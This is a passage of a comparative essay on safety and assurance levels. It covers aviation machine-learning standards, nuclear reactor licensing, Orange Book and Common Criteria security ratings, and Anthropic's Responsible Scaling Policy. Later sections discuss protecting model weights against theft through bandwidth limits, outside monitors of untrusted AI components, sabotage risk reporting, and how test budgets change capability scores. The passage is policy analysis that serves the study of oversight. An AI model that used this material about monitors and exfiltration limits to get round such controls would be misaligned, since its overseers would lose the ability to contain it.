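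A technique could move from Class III to Class II as researchers learn how to check it, without anyone changing the SILs. However, TR 5469 provides only guidance. ISO and IEC began work on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, to set requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its concept paper on AI, lists learning assurance among the new concepts it developed for data-driven systems. Learning assurance is meant to control errors in how a system learns, much as DO-178 controls errors in how people write code. Developers first define the operating conditions, such as weather, light and types of runway. They then have to show that their data represents those conditions, that training followed a controlled process, and that the model works on data not used in training. They also have to check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one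 they trained.

For a neural network, test coverage of the operating conditions is far more informative than coverage of the code. The scrambled network would immediately fail tests run under those conditions. But coverage of conditions depends on which conditions someone thought to list. A team that records weather and time of day but not wet roads can have a complete data set by its own measure and still miss the same fault.

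SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been turning these ideas into a standard since 2019, which will be called both ARP6983 and ED-324. Their committee presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies three assumptions that machine learning breaks: engineers work from requirements, they write designs that other people can read, and they can trace code to a function. With machine learning, engineers work from data instead, and they can't directly understand the model's design or trace its details to functional needs.

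The draft allows only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and only if the model stops learning before it enters service. Developers can't use such a model for anything above Level C. The committee presents this cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

The cap makes reasonable sense given the dispute over process evidence. At Level C, an assessor needs much less confidence that software has no faults, so weak knowledge of a new method does less damage. DO-178B also required no more than statement coverage at that level, so the cap keeps machine learning out of the levels where a full coverage score was supposed to mean the most. But a network that avoided collisions better than existing software couldn't qualify for a Level A function under this standard, even with excellent evidence.

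Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the document as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December. Supporting material, including a study of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), is due in June 2027.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers systems that assist people (Level 1 on EASA's AI scale) and systems that work with them (Level 2). Unlike DO-178's levels, these describe how work is divided between people and machine, so a Level 2 system is not necessarily more dangerous than a Level 1 system. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular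 areas of aviation.

The proposed requirements seem only partly technology-independent, although Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* describes them that way. They don't favour one kind of network, but the proposal is about data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning, so something else would have to govern other systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. Before the first proposal had become a rule, a June concept paper had already extended the framework to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules), and to more autonomous Level 3 systems.

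The network itself may not need a high level. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend treating machine-learning components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside while they run. For example, a network could propose a flight path, and a small conventional program could reject any path that came too close to the ground. Developers could build that program to Level A with the usual evidence, so Level A would still mean what it does now.

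This works if a simple program can recognise a dangerous output. It is much harder for perception, since a program that checks whether the network has seen a runway also has to recognise runways. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a checker may need machine learning too. They ask that it differ from the system it monitors, but someone then has to show that the two won't make the same mistake on the same input.

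## Levels built around one kind of machine: reactors and secure computers

Designers of new reactors have a more basic problem than engineers who put neural networks into aircraft, because some American safety rules refer to parts their reactors don't have. Makers of secure computers had much the same problem in the 1980s, when official ratings described a single shared computer but customers were starting to buy networks.

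### Measuring a reactor by damage to its core

American power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools solid uranium fuel sealed inside metal tubes called cladding. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or its predecessor used Part 50, the older of the NRC's two traditional sets of licensing rules, to license 92 of the reactors operating in early 2024.

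One of those rules, 10 CFR 50.46, limits what may happen to the cladding if a reactor loses its cooling water. The cladding must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17% of its thickness. The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding reacted. These limits make sense for zirconium alloys, which react with steam when very hot, give off heat and hydrogen, and become brittle. But the rule also named two specific alloys, Zircaloy and ZIRLO, so operators who wanted to use M5, another zirconium alloy, had to ask for exemptions.

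Engineers also rate a whole plant by its core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the fuel. The usual target is below 10^-4, or less than one accident per 10,000 years for each reactor. If 94 reactors all barely met it, together they would average about one such accident a century.

The target is a proxy for the risk of death. In 1986 the NRC adopted two quantitative health objectives. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. White (2024) explains in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* that such small additions are almost impossible to measure directly, so NRC staff worked out substitutes that were easier to calculate. These included core damage frequency and a target of 10^-6 per year for large releases of radioactive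 material.

The staff derived the substitutes by modelling a severe accident in which radioactive material bypasses the containment building of a light-water reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts. White points out that a 5-megawatt microreactor, with about 1/490 of the power, would contain far less radioactive material. The same core damage target would still apply to it, and may be far stricter than the health objectives require for a reactor that small.

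### When the fuel is already molten

Some proposed reactors use uranium dissolved in hot liquid salt. Jensen Hughes' *Risk Metrics Options for Advanced Reactor Risk Analysis*, a page from an engineering consultancy, notes that core damage in the sense of a "core melt" may be impossible to define for such a reactor, because its fuel is liquid in normal operation.

An engineer could still try to apply the old measure. If core damage means melted fuel, the reactor counts as damaged whenever it runs. If it means failed cladding, the reactor's core damage frequency is zero because it has no cladding. It would then meet the 10^-4 target, but that would not be evidence that it is safe.

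The measure could also miss accidents that start outside the core. Operators of a molten-salt reactor may draw radioactive gases off the fuel and store them elsewhere in the plant, and a leak from that store could expose people nearby.

The NRC could still license unusual designs by granting exemptions, as it did when it gave Kairos Power and Abilene Christian University construction permits for test and research reactors. White accepts that this can work but considers it inefficient for large numbers of applications. Each applicant has to work out which rules apply and what should replace the others, and the answers may change from one review to the next.

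### Plotting frequency against dose

The replacement method came from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), usually called NEI 18-04. Designers list what could go wrong in their particular plant. They then estimate how often each sequence of events would happen and what radiation dose a person at the site boundary would receive over the following 30 days.

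The designers then plot each sequence on a graph of frequency against dose and compare it with a target line. These points fix the line's shape:

| Frequency per plant per year | Target dose (rem) | Frequency × dose (rem per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10^-1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10^-2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10^-4 | 25 | 0.0025 |
| 5 × 10^-7 | 750 | 0.000375 |

For comparison, NEI's figures imply that natural background radiation gives an average person about 0.3 rem a year. A dose of 750 rem would kill most people who received it.

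The line between the points is straight on a logarithmic graph, so the target for an event expected once in 1,000 years is 5 rem. The last column falls by design as the doses grow, because NEI wants severe accidents to be disproportionately rare, not just rare enough to keep expected harm equal.

Frequency also determines an event's category. Events expected at least once a century are anticipated operational occurrences. Those expected with a frequency between 10^-4 and 10^-2 per year are design basis events, and those between 5 × 10^-7 and 10^-4 are beyond design basis events. Applicants had traditionally chosen their events from lists compiled for light-water reactors, which would be of little use to the designer of a molten-salt plant.

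A designer could make an accident look acceptable on such a graph by splitting it into several rarer ones. An accident with a frequency of 10^-3 and a dose of 20 rem would be at four times its target. If the designer described it as ten slightly different accidents with frequencies of 10^-4, each would have a target of 25 rem and fall below it. NEI therefore groups sequences that unfold in similar ways and adds up their frequencies. It also sets limits for the whole plant, including average individual risks of 5 × 10^-7 per year for early death within a mile of the site boundary and 2 × 10^-6 per year for fatal cancer within ten miles. These limits come from the 1986 health objectives.

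The same analysis sorts equipment into three classes. Safety-related equipment is what the designer relies on to keep design basis events within the target and to stop the worst of the rarer events from becoming more frequent. Other equipment gets special treatment, such as extra testing, if it matters enough to the plant's risk or provides a needed extra layer of protection. Everything else gets no special treatment. To see whether a pump matters enough to the plant's risk, for example, an engineer assumes it fails and checks whether any event would then exceed the target. The engineer also checks whether events involving the pump's failure contribute more than 1% of a whole-plant limit.

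That last test corrects a less obvious bias. Engineers used to rank components by their share of a plant's total risk, so in a very safe reactor, a valve that accounted for half of a tiny risk could rank as highly important. NEI compares the valve's contribution to risk with a fixed limit instead, so a safer design can have fewer important parts.

The graph works for a molten-salt reactor because it includes every source of radioactive material in the plant and doesn't depend on a definition of core damage. The frequencies are its weak point, because nobody can observe an event expected once in two million years and a new design has no operating history. Analysts have to calculate them from estimates of how parts and people fail, and could leave out a kind of accident nobody has thought of. NEI asks for uncertainty ranges, several layers of protection and a conservative analysis of selected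 accidents. It also says the graph's line does not divide acceptable results from unacceptable ones.

The NRC endorsed the next revision of NEI 18-04 as one acceptable method of compliance for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The old rules stayed in place, so a designer who followed NEI 18-04 still had to satisfy them or ask for exemptions.

### A licensing rule for any reactor

In 2019, Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write a rule, known as Part 53, that any reactor technology could use. An early draft contained two frameworks, one based on risk and the other close to the traditional approach for light-water reactors.

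The staff also wanted to make the 1986 health objectives binding for the first time. White argues that applicants could have shown compliance only with a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of calculation that produces the frequencies in NEI's graph. The draft's evidence rule would then have depended on one method of analysis, even though the objectives seem well suited to a technology-neutral tier because they concern deaths and don't mention a reactor's design. White works for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that had asked the NRC for a more flexible rule, but all four commissioners also rejected the binding objectives. In March 2024 they told the staff to let applicants propose a "comprehensive plant risk metric" instead.

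The staff published a revised proposal that October. The NRC received 152 submissions containing 915 comments, according to its response to them (NRC, 2026). The NRC approved the final rule in March 2026, and its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) gives 29 April as the rule's effective date. Part 53 is optional. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older routes remain open and that developers of existing technologies can also use the new one.

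*Part 53*, the NRC's summary of the rule, describes an approach based largely on the project that produced NEI 18-04. Applicants propose features that achieve safety objectives, and may evaluate risk with a probabilistic assessment, other systematic methods or both. They can replace the traditional containment building with a set of barriers that together hold back radioactive material.

The rule also drops the single-failure criterion, which required safety systems to keep working after any one component failed, however unlikely that failure was. The NRC reasons that a risk assessment addresses the same risks better. The NRC may also allow reactors in places with more than about 25,000 residents, after weighing the risks to society against the benefits. Part 53 relies more heavily on the risk assessment being right than the old rules did, since under those rules a plant also had to meet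 fixed requirements that would often have made an error in the assessment harmless.

Some of the criticism comes from supporters of nuclear power. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* calls the rule a hybrid with no clear definition of "safe enough". The NRC refers to the health objectives without making them binding, and asks for comprehensive risk metrics without giving a baseline. Applicants gain flexibility but can't be sure in advance what the agency will accept.

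Critics also disagree about how much Part 53 should depend on probabilistic assessment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) objected that the proposed rule required an assessment of all hazards, and asked the NRC to accept a wider range of methods. The final wording appears to grant much of this request. Yet Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes probabilistic assessment as central to classifying equipment and planning for emergencies. Alternatives may be legal but hard to use until an applicant gets one approved.

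Campbell also reports that the final rule dropped a proposed duty to keep public doses from the plant's radioactive discharges as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC said its general radiation standards were sufficient. A technology-neutral rule could have kept this duty, since any kind of reactor can reduce its discharges. To judge whether Part 53 is as protective as the old rules, people therefore have to separate the changes that new reactors required from those regulators made for other reasons.

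On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul that would amend Part 53 and the older routes. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of the year. In October the NRC finalised a narrower rule on evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants may now reuse data from federal demonstration reactors if they identify how the commercial plant differs in design, site or hazards.

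Opponents of the October rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that it could weaken independent review. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* also quotes an NRC commissioner, Bradley Crowell, who told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". That loss would be a problem under any rule, but more so under a flexible one, which leaves more to the reviewers' judgement.

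### The Orange Book's single machine

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for rating the security of computers, and it revised them in 1985. People called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. The Pentagon worried mainly about large computers shared by people with different security clearances. A hidden program on such a computer could copy Top Secret files to a place where a user cleared only for Secret material could read them.

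| Class | What it added |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for systems that met no higher class |
| C1 | Users could control access to their own files |
| C2 | Individual logins and records of who did what |
| B1 | Security labels and mandatory access control |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy and a search for hidden channels |
| B3 | A small, simple security core that testers found highly resistant to attack |
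| A1 | The same functions as B3, with formal verification of the design |

Under mandatory access control, the system enforces the labels and users can't override them. A program running at Secret can't read a Top Secret file or write to an unclassified one. For class A1, developers also had to specify the design mathematically and show by formal methods that it obeyed the security policy.

Each class therefore combined a set of features with a degree of checking. This suited the Pentagon's shared computers, where more sensitive secrets required both stronger separation and stronger evidence that the separation worked, but it made the ratings awkward for almost everyone else.

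In 1987 the computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error than about keeping secrets. A bank, for example, wants to stop the same clerk from both approving and sending a payment. Labels such as Secret and Top Secret don't help much with that, but a bank that wanted a product checked to B2 standard had to buy the labels too. The requirements suited a firewall even less, since it filters traffic between networks and may have no ordinary users.

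Systems with high ratings were also hard to sell. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years developing a security system for its VAX computers meant to reach A1, then cancelled it in 1990 before general sale. Evaluations could take so long that the vendor had replaced the product before it was rated.

### Why rated machines did not make a rated network

Connecting two computers can create a risk that neither has alone. Suppose one computer holds Top Secret and Secret files, and another holds Secret and Confidential files. Assessors approve each one to keep its two neighbouring levels separate. The owners then connect the computers to exchange Secret files.

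An attacker who defeats the first machine can relabel a Top Secret file as Secret and send it to the second. If he also defeats the second machine, he can relabel the file as Confidential, and people with only that clearance can read it. The network now has to separate Top Secret from Confidential, a wider gap than either machine was rated for, although both ratings are still correct for each machine on its own.

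The government described this cascading problem in the Red Book, a 1987 volume that interpreted the Orange Book for networks. It published another for databases in 1991. Officials could extend the criteria to new technology this way, but each extension took years, and the original classes still described a shared machine.

The gap affected ordinary products too. In 1995, Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating for a configuration without networking. Most organisations that bought it presumably wanted to connect it to a network, so they could learn little from the rating about the system they ran.

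### Features separate from checking

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom chose a different structure for their joint criteria, ITSEC, which the European Commission published in 1991. Under ITSEC, a product's sponsor wrote a security target that described the threats and what the product did about them. Assessors then graded how thoroughly they had checked those claims, from E0 for inadequate assurance to E6, which required formal methods. (American standards-setters later separated the parts of their digital identity levels for a similar reason.)

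A firewall could now reach a high level without features that were useless to it. Sponsors who wanted something familiar could still choose example sets of features modelled on the Orange Book.

As a result, buyers had more to read. They could tell roughly what a machine did from its Orange Book class, but a product rated E3 could be a firewall, a database or a smart card. Even two firewalls at E3 might address different threats, because their sponsors had written different targets. A sponsor could also get a respectable level for narrow claims and hope that customers looked only at the number.

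North American and European governments developed the Common Criteria together, keeping the separation while trying to restore comparability. The first version appeared in 1996, and the Criteria became an international standard in 1999. They define seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, which rests mainly on functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. They also include protection profiles, which are reusable statements of what a type of product must do and which threats it must resist. If two firewalls meet the same profile at the same level, a buyer can reasonably compare them.

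In 2002 Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4, the highest level at which governments then generally recognised one another's certificates. The profile it met assumed well-managed users who were not hostile, and called for protection against casual or accidental breaches. The following August, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate had not shown that the system could resist determined attackers on the internet, so the worm didn't prove that the assessors had made a mistake. But a customer who saw only "EAL4" could easily have concluded that the system was secure against such attackers.

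### Back to naming product types

The EALs were general because they graded the work of developers and assessors. At higher levels, developers supplied more detailed design documents and assessors examined them more closely. But a laboratory could spend months on documents without running the attacks that mattered most for a given kind of product, and two laboratories might test the same feature differently. Developers also complained about the cost and delay.

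Around 2010 the US scheme, run by the National Security Agency, began to replace EAL evaluations with profiles for each product type. Canada and Australia moved in the same direction. In 2014 the countries that recognise one another's certificates agreed to limit recognition mostly to jointly written profiles, or to EAL2 and below where a product didn't use one.

The new profiles contain specific tests. For a network device, a laboratory might present an expired security certificate and confirm that the device refuses the connection. That result is more useful to a buyer than knowing that someone reviewed the design methodically. Different laboratories are also more likely to reach the same result, and developers can run the tests themselves beforehand.

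However, the profiles again name technology. Profile writers have to decide what counts as a mobile device or a firewall, and a product that combines several functions may need several profiles. A profile that lists acceptable encryption algorithms needs a new edition when cryptographers replace them. A new type of product may have no profile, and the American scheme does not accept products without one for evaluation.

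The change also made many evaluations less demanding, because the common profiles typically require far less analysis of a product's design than EAL4 did. This may be a good trade-off for an office router, where a few well-chosen tests catch the usual mistakes, but it is less suitable for a chip that protects bank cards against skilled attackers. European governments have kept higher levels for such products, usually together with a smart card profile.

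### Why the two fields moved in opposite directions

Reactor regulators moved away from naming a technology, while much of the security field went back to it. This probably has a lot to do with what each field can measure. All reactors can expose people to radiation, and a given dose does the same harm whatever the design, so NEI could put a gas-cooled reactor and a molten-salt reactor on one graph. Security assessors have no comparable unit. They can't say how many break-ins a year an EAL4 product should suffer, and attackers change their methods once a product is on sale. The general levels measured effort instead, which was a poor substitute for knowing what to test.

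The number of cases matters too. The NRC reviews a small number of reactor designs, and each one justifies years of expert attention. Security laboratories evaluate many products that may be out of date in a few years, so they gain more from a fixed list of tests. These lists also become outdated, but a committee that meets regularly can revise one faster than Congress and the NRC produced Part 53.

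Both fields still rely on judgement about new technology, but they assign it to different people. A company with a new kind of security product has to wait for a committee to write a profile before it can get an American evaluation. A reactor designer can apply under Part 53 straight away, but then has to persuade the NRC's reviewers that its measure of risk is good.

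## AI Safety Levels and AI Assurance Levels

Anthropic writes and revises its own AI Safety Levels, so it doesn't have to wait for Congress or a standards committee when AI methods change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the ninth version in less than three years. Some revisions replaced methods that had gone out of date or seemed likely to, but the largest, in February 2026, had mostly other causes.

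### Levels for systems nobody had built

The first version, from September 2023, was loosely based on biosafety levels. According to *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), ASL-1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs, ASL-2 covered the general-purpose models of the day, and ASL-3 covered models with certain dangerous capabilities.

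Anthropic pointed out that the highest biosafety levels cover particular existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs would have to cover AI systems that nobody had built yet. It put off defining the higher ASLs because definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time".

This kept Anthropic from naming the wrong method too early, but Kasirzadeh objected that it let the standards keep changing. A developer could keep postponing difficult safety measures to a level it had not yet defined. The objection has held up fairly well, since Anthropic still described its higher levels as largely undefined in February 2026.

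Kasirzadeh also treats the levels as a form of measurement, much as Cronbach and Meehl treated psychological tests. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic infers it from test results and how it deploys a model. The inference can fail if people make a model more capable after Anthropic classifies it, for example by giving it tools or more inference compute. It can also fail if several models are dangerous together even though each is below the threshold on its own.

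Before the first major revision in October 2024, "ASL" referred both to a class of models and to the safeguards around them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the revision limited the term to the safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them. Anthropic could then revise the thresholds and the safeguards independently.

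The same revision removed several named methods because such methods go out of date. Anthropic stopped specifying its capability tests in advance, since its most accurate tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one. It also replaced a detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with the results those safeguards had to achieve.

### Effective compute as a prompt for testing

The policy kept one method from version 1.0 to version 2.2, calling for new capability tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute". Anthropic defines this measure to include better algorithms as well as more computation. Effective compute has risen by a factor of K if a new model performs as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have after training with K times the compute.

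Suppose developers train a model with twice the compute of its predecessor, but a better algorithm makes it perform as if they had used eight times as much. Anthropic has to test the model because its effective compute has risen eightfold. Under a legal threshold based only on raw FLOP, the increase would count as a doubling.

Effective compute refers to a pretrained model, however, so it leaves out what developers add later through fine-tuning, better prompts or software tools. Anthropic had no good way to measure those gains and used the calendar instead, with new tests after six months of accumulated improvements. (The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that teams were running frequent tests at the expense of better ones.)

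Testing on a fixed schedule works well if improvements arrive at a steady rate. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after pretraining had been worth a factor of three per year, or about 1.7 (√3) over six months. If a new way of training models to reason produced a tenfold improvement in a single month, the schedule would not account for it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could order tests early, but someone would first have to notice the jump.

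A mistake here would delay testing but would not directly put a model in the wrong tier. Anthropic also called effective compute an open research question and said it might later use a different measure.

Effective compute mattered more in the highest threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross that threshold if it could cause two years' worth of growth in effective compute within one year. Anthropic put average growth between 2018 and 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth came to roughly 1,000-fold. In April 2026, with version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant a doubling of the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities. That wording depends less on a theory of how compute produces capability, but it leaves assessors without a number to check.

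### Security defined by the attacker

The threshold that led to ASL-3 includes almost nothing about how developers make a model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic asked how much a model would help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It assumed they had funding and up to a year, and compared what they could do with the model to what they could have done with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic would ask the same question about a small distilled model and a huge one trained from scratch.

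Anthropic similarly defined ASL-3 security by listing the attackers it had to protect model weights against. The list included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources. A new encryption technique or kind of data centre would not make this definition obsolete.

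Some measures of effort remained, such as Anthropic's expectation that 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security or something close to it. That figure could become a poor guide if AI systems took over much of the work.

Anthropic explicitly allowed substitutes for the usual safeguards in two situations. It could give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provided "equivalent levels of assurance". It could also use temporary measures that were faster or simpler to put in place, if they gave the same assurance as the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic itself judged whether a substitute was good enough. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the temporary measures, and would then share their plan with the board.

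An outcome requirement can still rule out a method in practice. For ASL-3 deployment, testers had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the system. Anthropic noted that a model with released weights might be unable to pass, because anyone could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Version 2.2 does not ban open weights at ASL-3, but a developer releasing them would need a new kind of safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

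The list of attackers also made the level easy to redefine. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. According to Anthropic, earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. ASL-3 security therefore covered fewer attackers at the end of May than in April, although no technology had changed. Anthropic published the amendment, but a customer who knew only the level's name would have missed it.

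### How ASL-3 security came to centre on a few measures

Even when a safety level specifies an outcome, staff still have to choose methods. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is a personal account by Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's rewrite of the policy at Anthropic. He recalls that the effort to reach ASL-3 security came to focus on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing bandwidth.

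These bandwidth limits restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. They are useful because a frontier model's weights fill very large files. As a hypothetical example, if the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice. If developers found a way to store an equally capable model in a quarter of the space, copying it would take about three days. The security a bandwidth limit provides therefore depends on models staying large, so a tier can depend on a method that its definition doesn't mention.

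Karnofsky still considers the limits a fairly good bet. But he worries that the focus on them, and on protecting weights generally, may have drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wider range of threats.

He also says people at Anthropic were confused about the goal of ASL-3 security. Some thought it should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't have to stop such insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the bandwidth limits. Whether ASL-3 required those limits, the company's most prominent security measure, therefore depended on the interpretation. Karnofsky was defending a policy he had helped to write, but this part of his account is more believable because it doesn't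 flatter the company.

The deployment side went better. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting researchers to prioritise Constitutional Classifiers, because Anthropic had publicly committed to resisting misuse and needed a way to do it. Version 3.0 then made those classifiers the minimum for Anthropic's own safeguards. The requirement, which had originally specified an outcome, now included a method that had succeeded in meeting it.

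### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026

Anthropic gave three main reasons for version 3.0.

The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick, easy tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

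The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and policymakers had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

The third was that one company probably couldn't provide the safeguards the higher levels would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its own highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

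Few of these are cases of a method becoming obsolete. Anthropic didn't argue that a new kind of model had avoided its triggers, and it counted its ASL-3 safeguards among the policy's successes. The closest case is the ambiguity of the thresholds, because easy tests no longer helped to separate safer models from more dangerous ones. But this happened because models had become more knowledgeable, and it would have happened whatever method had made them so.

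Anthropic often handled the ambiguity by acting as if a model had crossed the threshold. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could not show that they were unnecessary. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so its duty to report no longer depended on a clear answer to that question.

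Karnofsky puts less weight on politics and more on flaws in the policy's design. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, possibly for years, at great cost and with little public benefit that he could see. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't believe Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions, though an outsider can't easily check that. A tier can also lose its validity in this way, even if the test is as good as ever, because the people who interpret the test have a strong reason to avoid a result with severe enough consequences.

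Anthropic also had a commercial interest in dropping its promise to pause, so its stated reasons deserve some caution. Karnofsky says openly that he doesn't want responsible companies to slow down while others continue.

Version 3.0 relies less on levels and more on descriptions of risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report that covers its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place, and gives an overall assessment. As with a safety case, Anthropic can discuss a new method without first amending a level, but readers have to follow an argument instead of relying on a label. The policy requires outside experts to review the reports only in certain circumstances. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave an external body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to request such a review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

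### The same model at different test budgets

Capability thresholds are supposed to apply no matter how developers build a model. But a tester has to decide how much inference compute and how many attempts to allow, and whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong. These choices are also methods, and they can change the result considerably.

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much inference compute affects evaluation results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten separate runs at each task. In five runs the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other five they only confirmed receiving it. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and could summarise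 its earlier work when the text became too long.

The runs were also much longer than usual. The table gives the average gain from extending the typical budget and the average gain from allowing more than one answer. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
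|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

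The two large gains from bigger budgets varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. HealthBench's two figures use different scoring, so they aren't directly comparable.

The cybersecurity results are probably more relevant to safety tiers. McFadyen and colleagues used data from a very similar set-up to examine ten models on 71 hacking exercises. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the results are a lower bound on what the models could do.

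Results also depend on how testers divide a budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved an average of 41.7% of the questions when they spent the whole budget on one long run. When the researchers split the same budget into ten shorter runs and counted a question as solved if any run succeeded, the average was 60.6%. If a company had set a threshold at 50%, the average result would have exceeded it only under the second protocol. On FrontierMath, by contrast, three of the newer models did worse when the researchers split the budget.

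Some of these gains would be hard to achieve in real use, because the researchers gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct. Answering repeatedly added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model learned whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Hackers usually get this feedback because they soon find out whether an attack worked.

The study shows that a score means little without the protocol used to produce it. In the earlier formula for when a tier remains valid under a new method, C would have to include the test budget and the rules for submitting answers as well as the score. The study doesn't show that any company put a model in the wrong tier, and none of the five main benchmarks is a capability threshold in Anthropic's policy.

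McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report performance across a range of budgets. Results at the high end indicate what a well-funded group could do, and results at the low end indicate what almost anyone could do. They also found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, because these models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A laboratory that keeps its test budget fixed from year to year may therefore underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

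Version 2.2 of the policy already addressed part of this by requiring Anthropic to give its testers enough resources to estimate what realistic attackers could achieve, including through fine-tuning and expert prompting. Basing the testing budget on attackers' resources is better than fixing a number of tokens, but someone still has to estimate what attackers can afford and raise that estimate when inference becomes cheaper.

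### Four levels of audit

The AI Assurance Levels grade how far people can rely on an audit, so an inadequate test should lower the audit's level without changing the model's tier. Brundage and colleagues describe the four levels as follows.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
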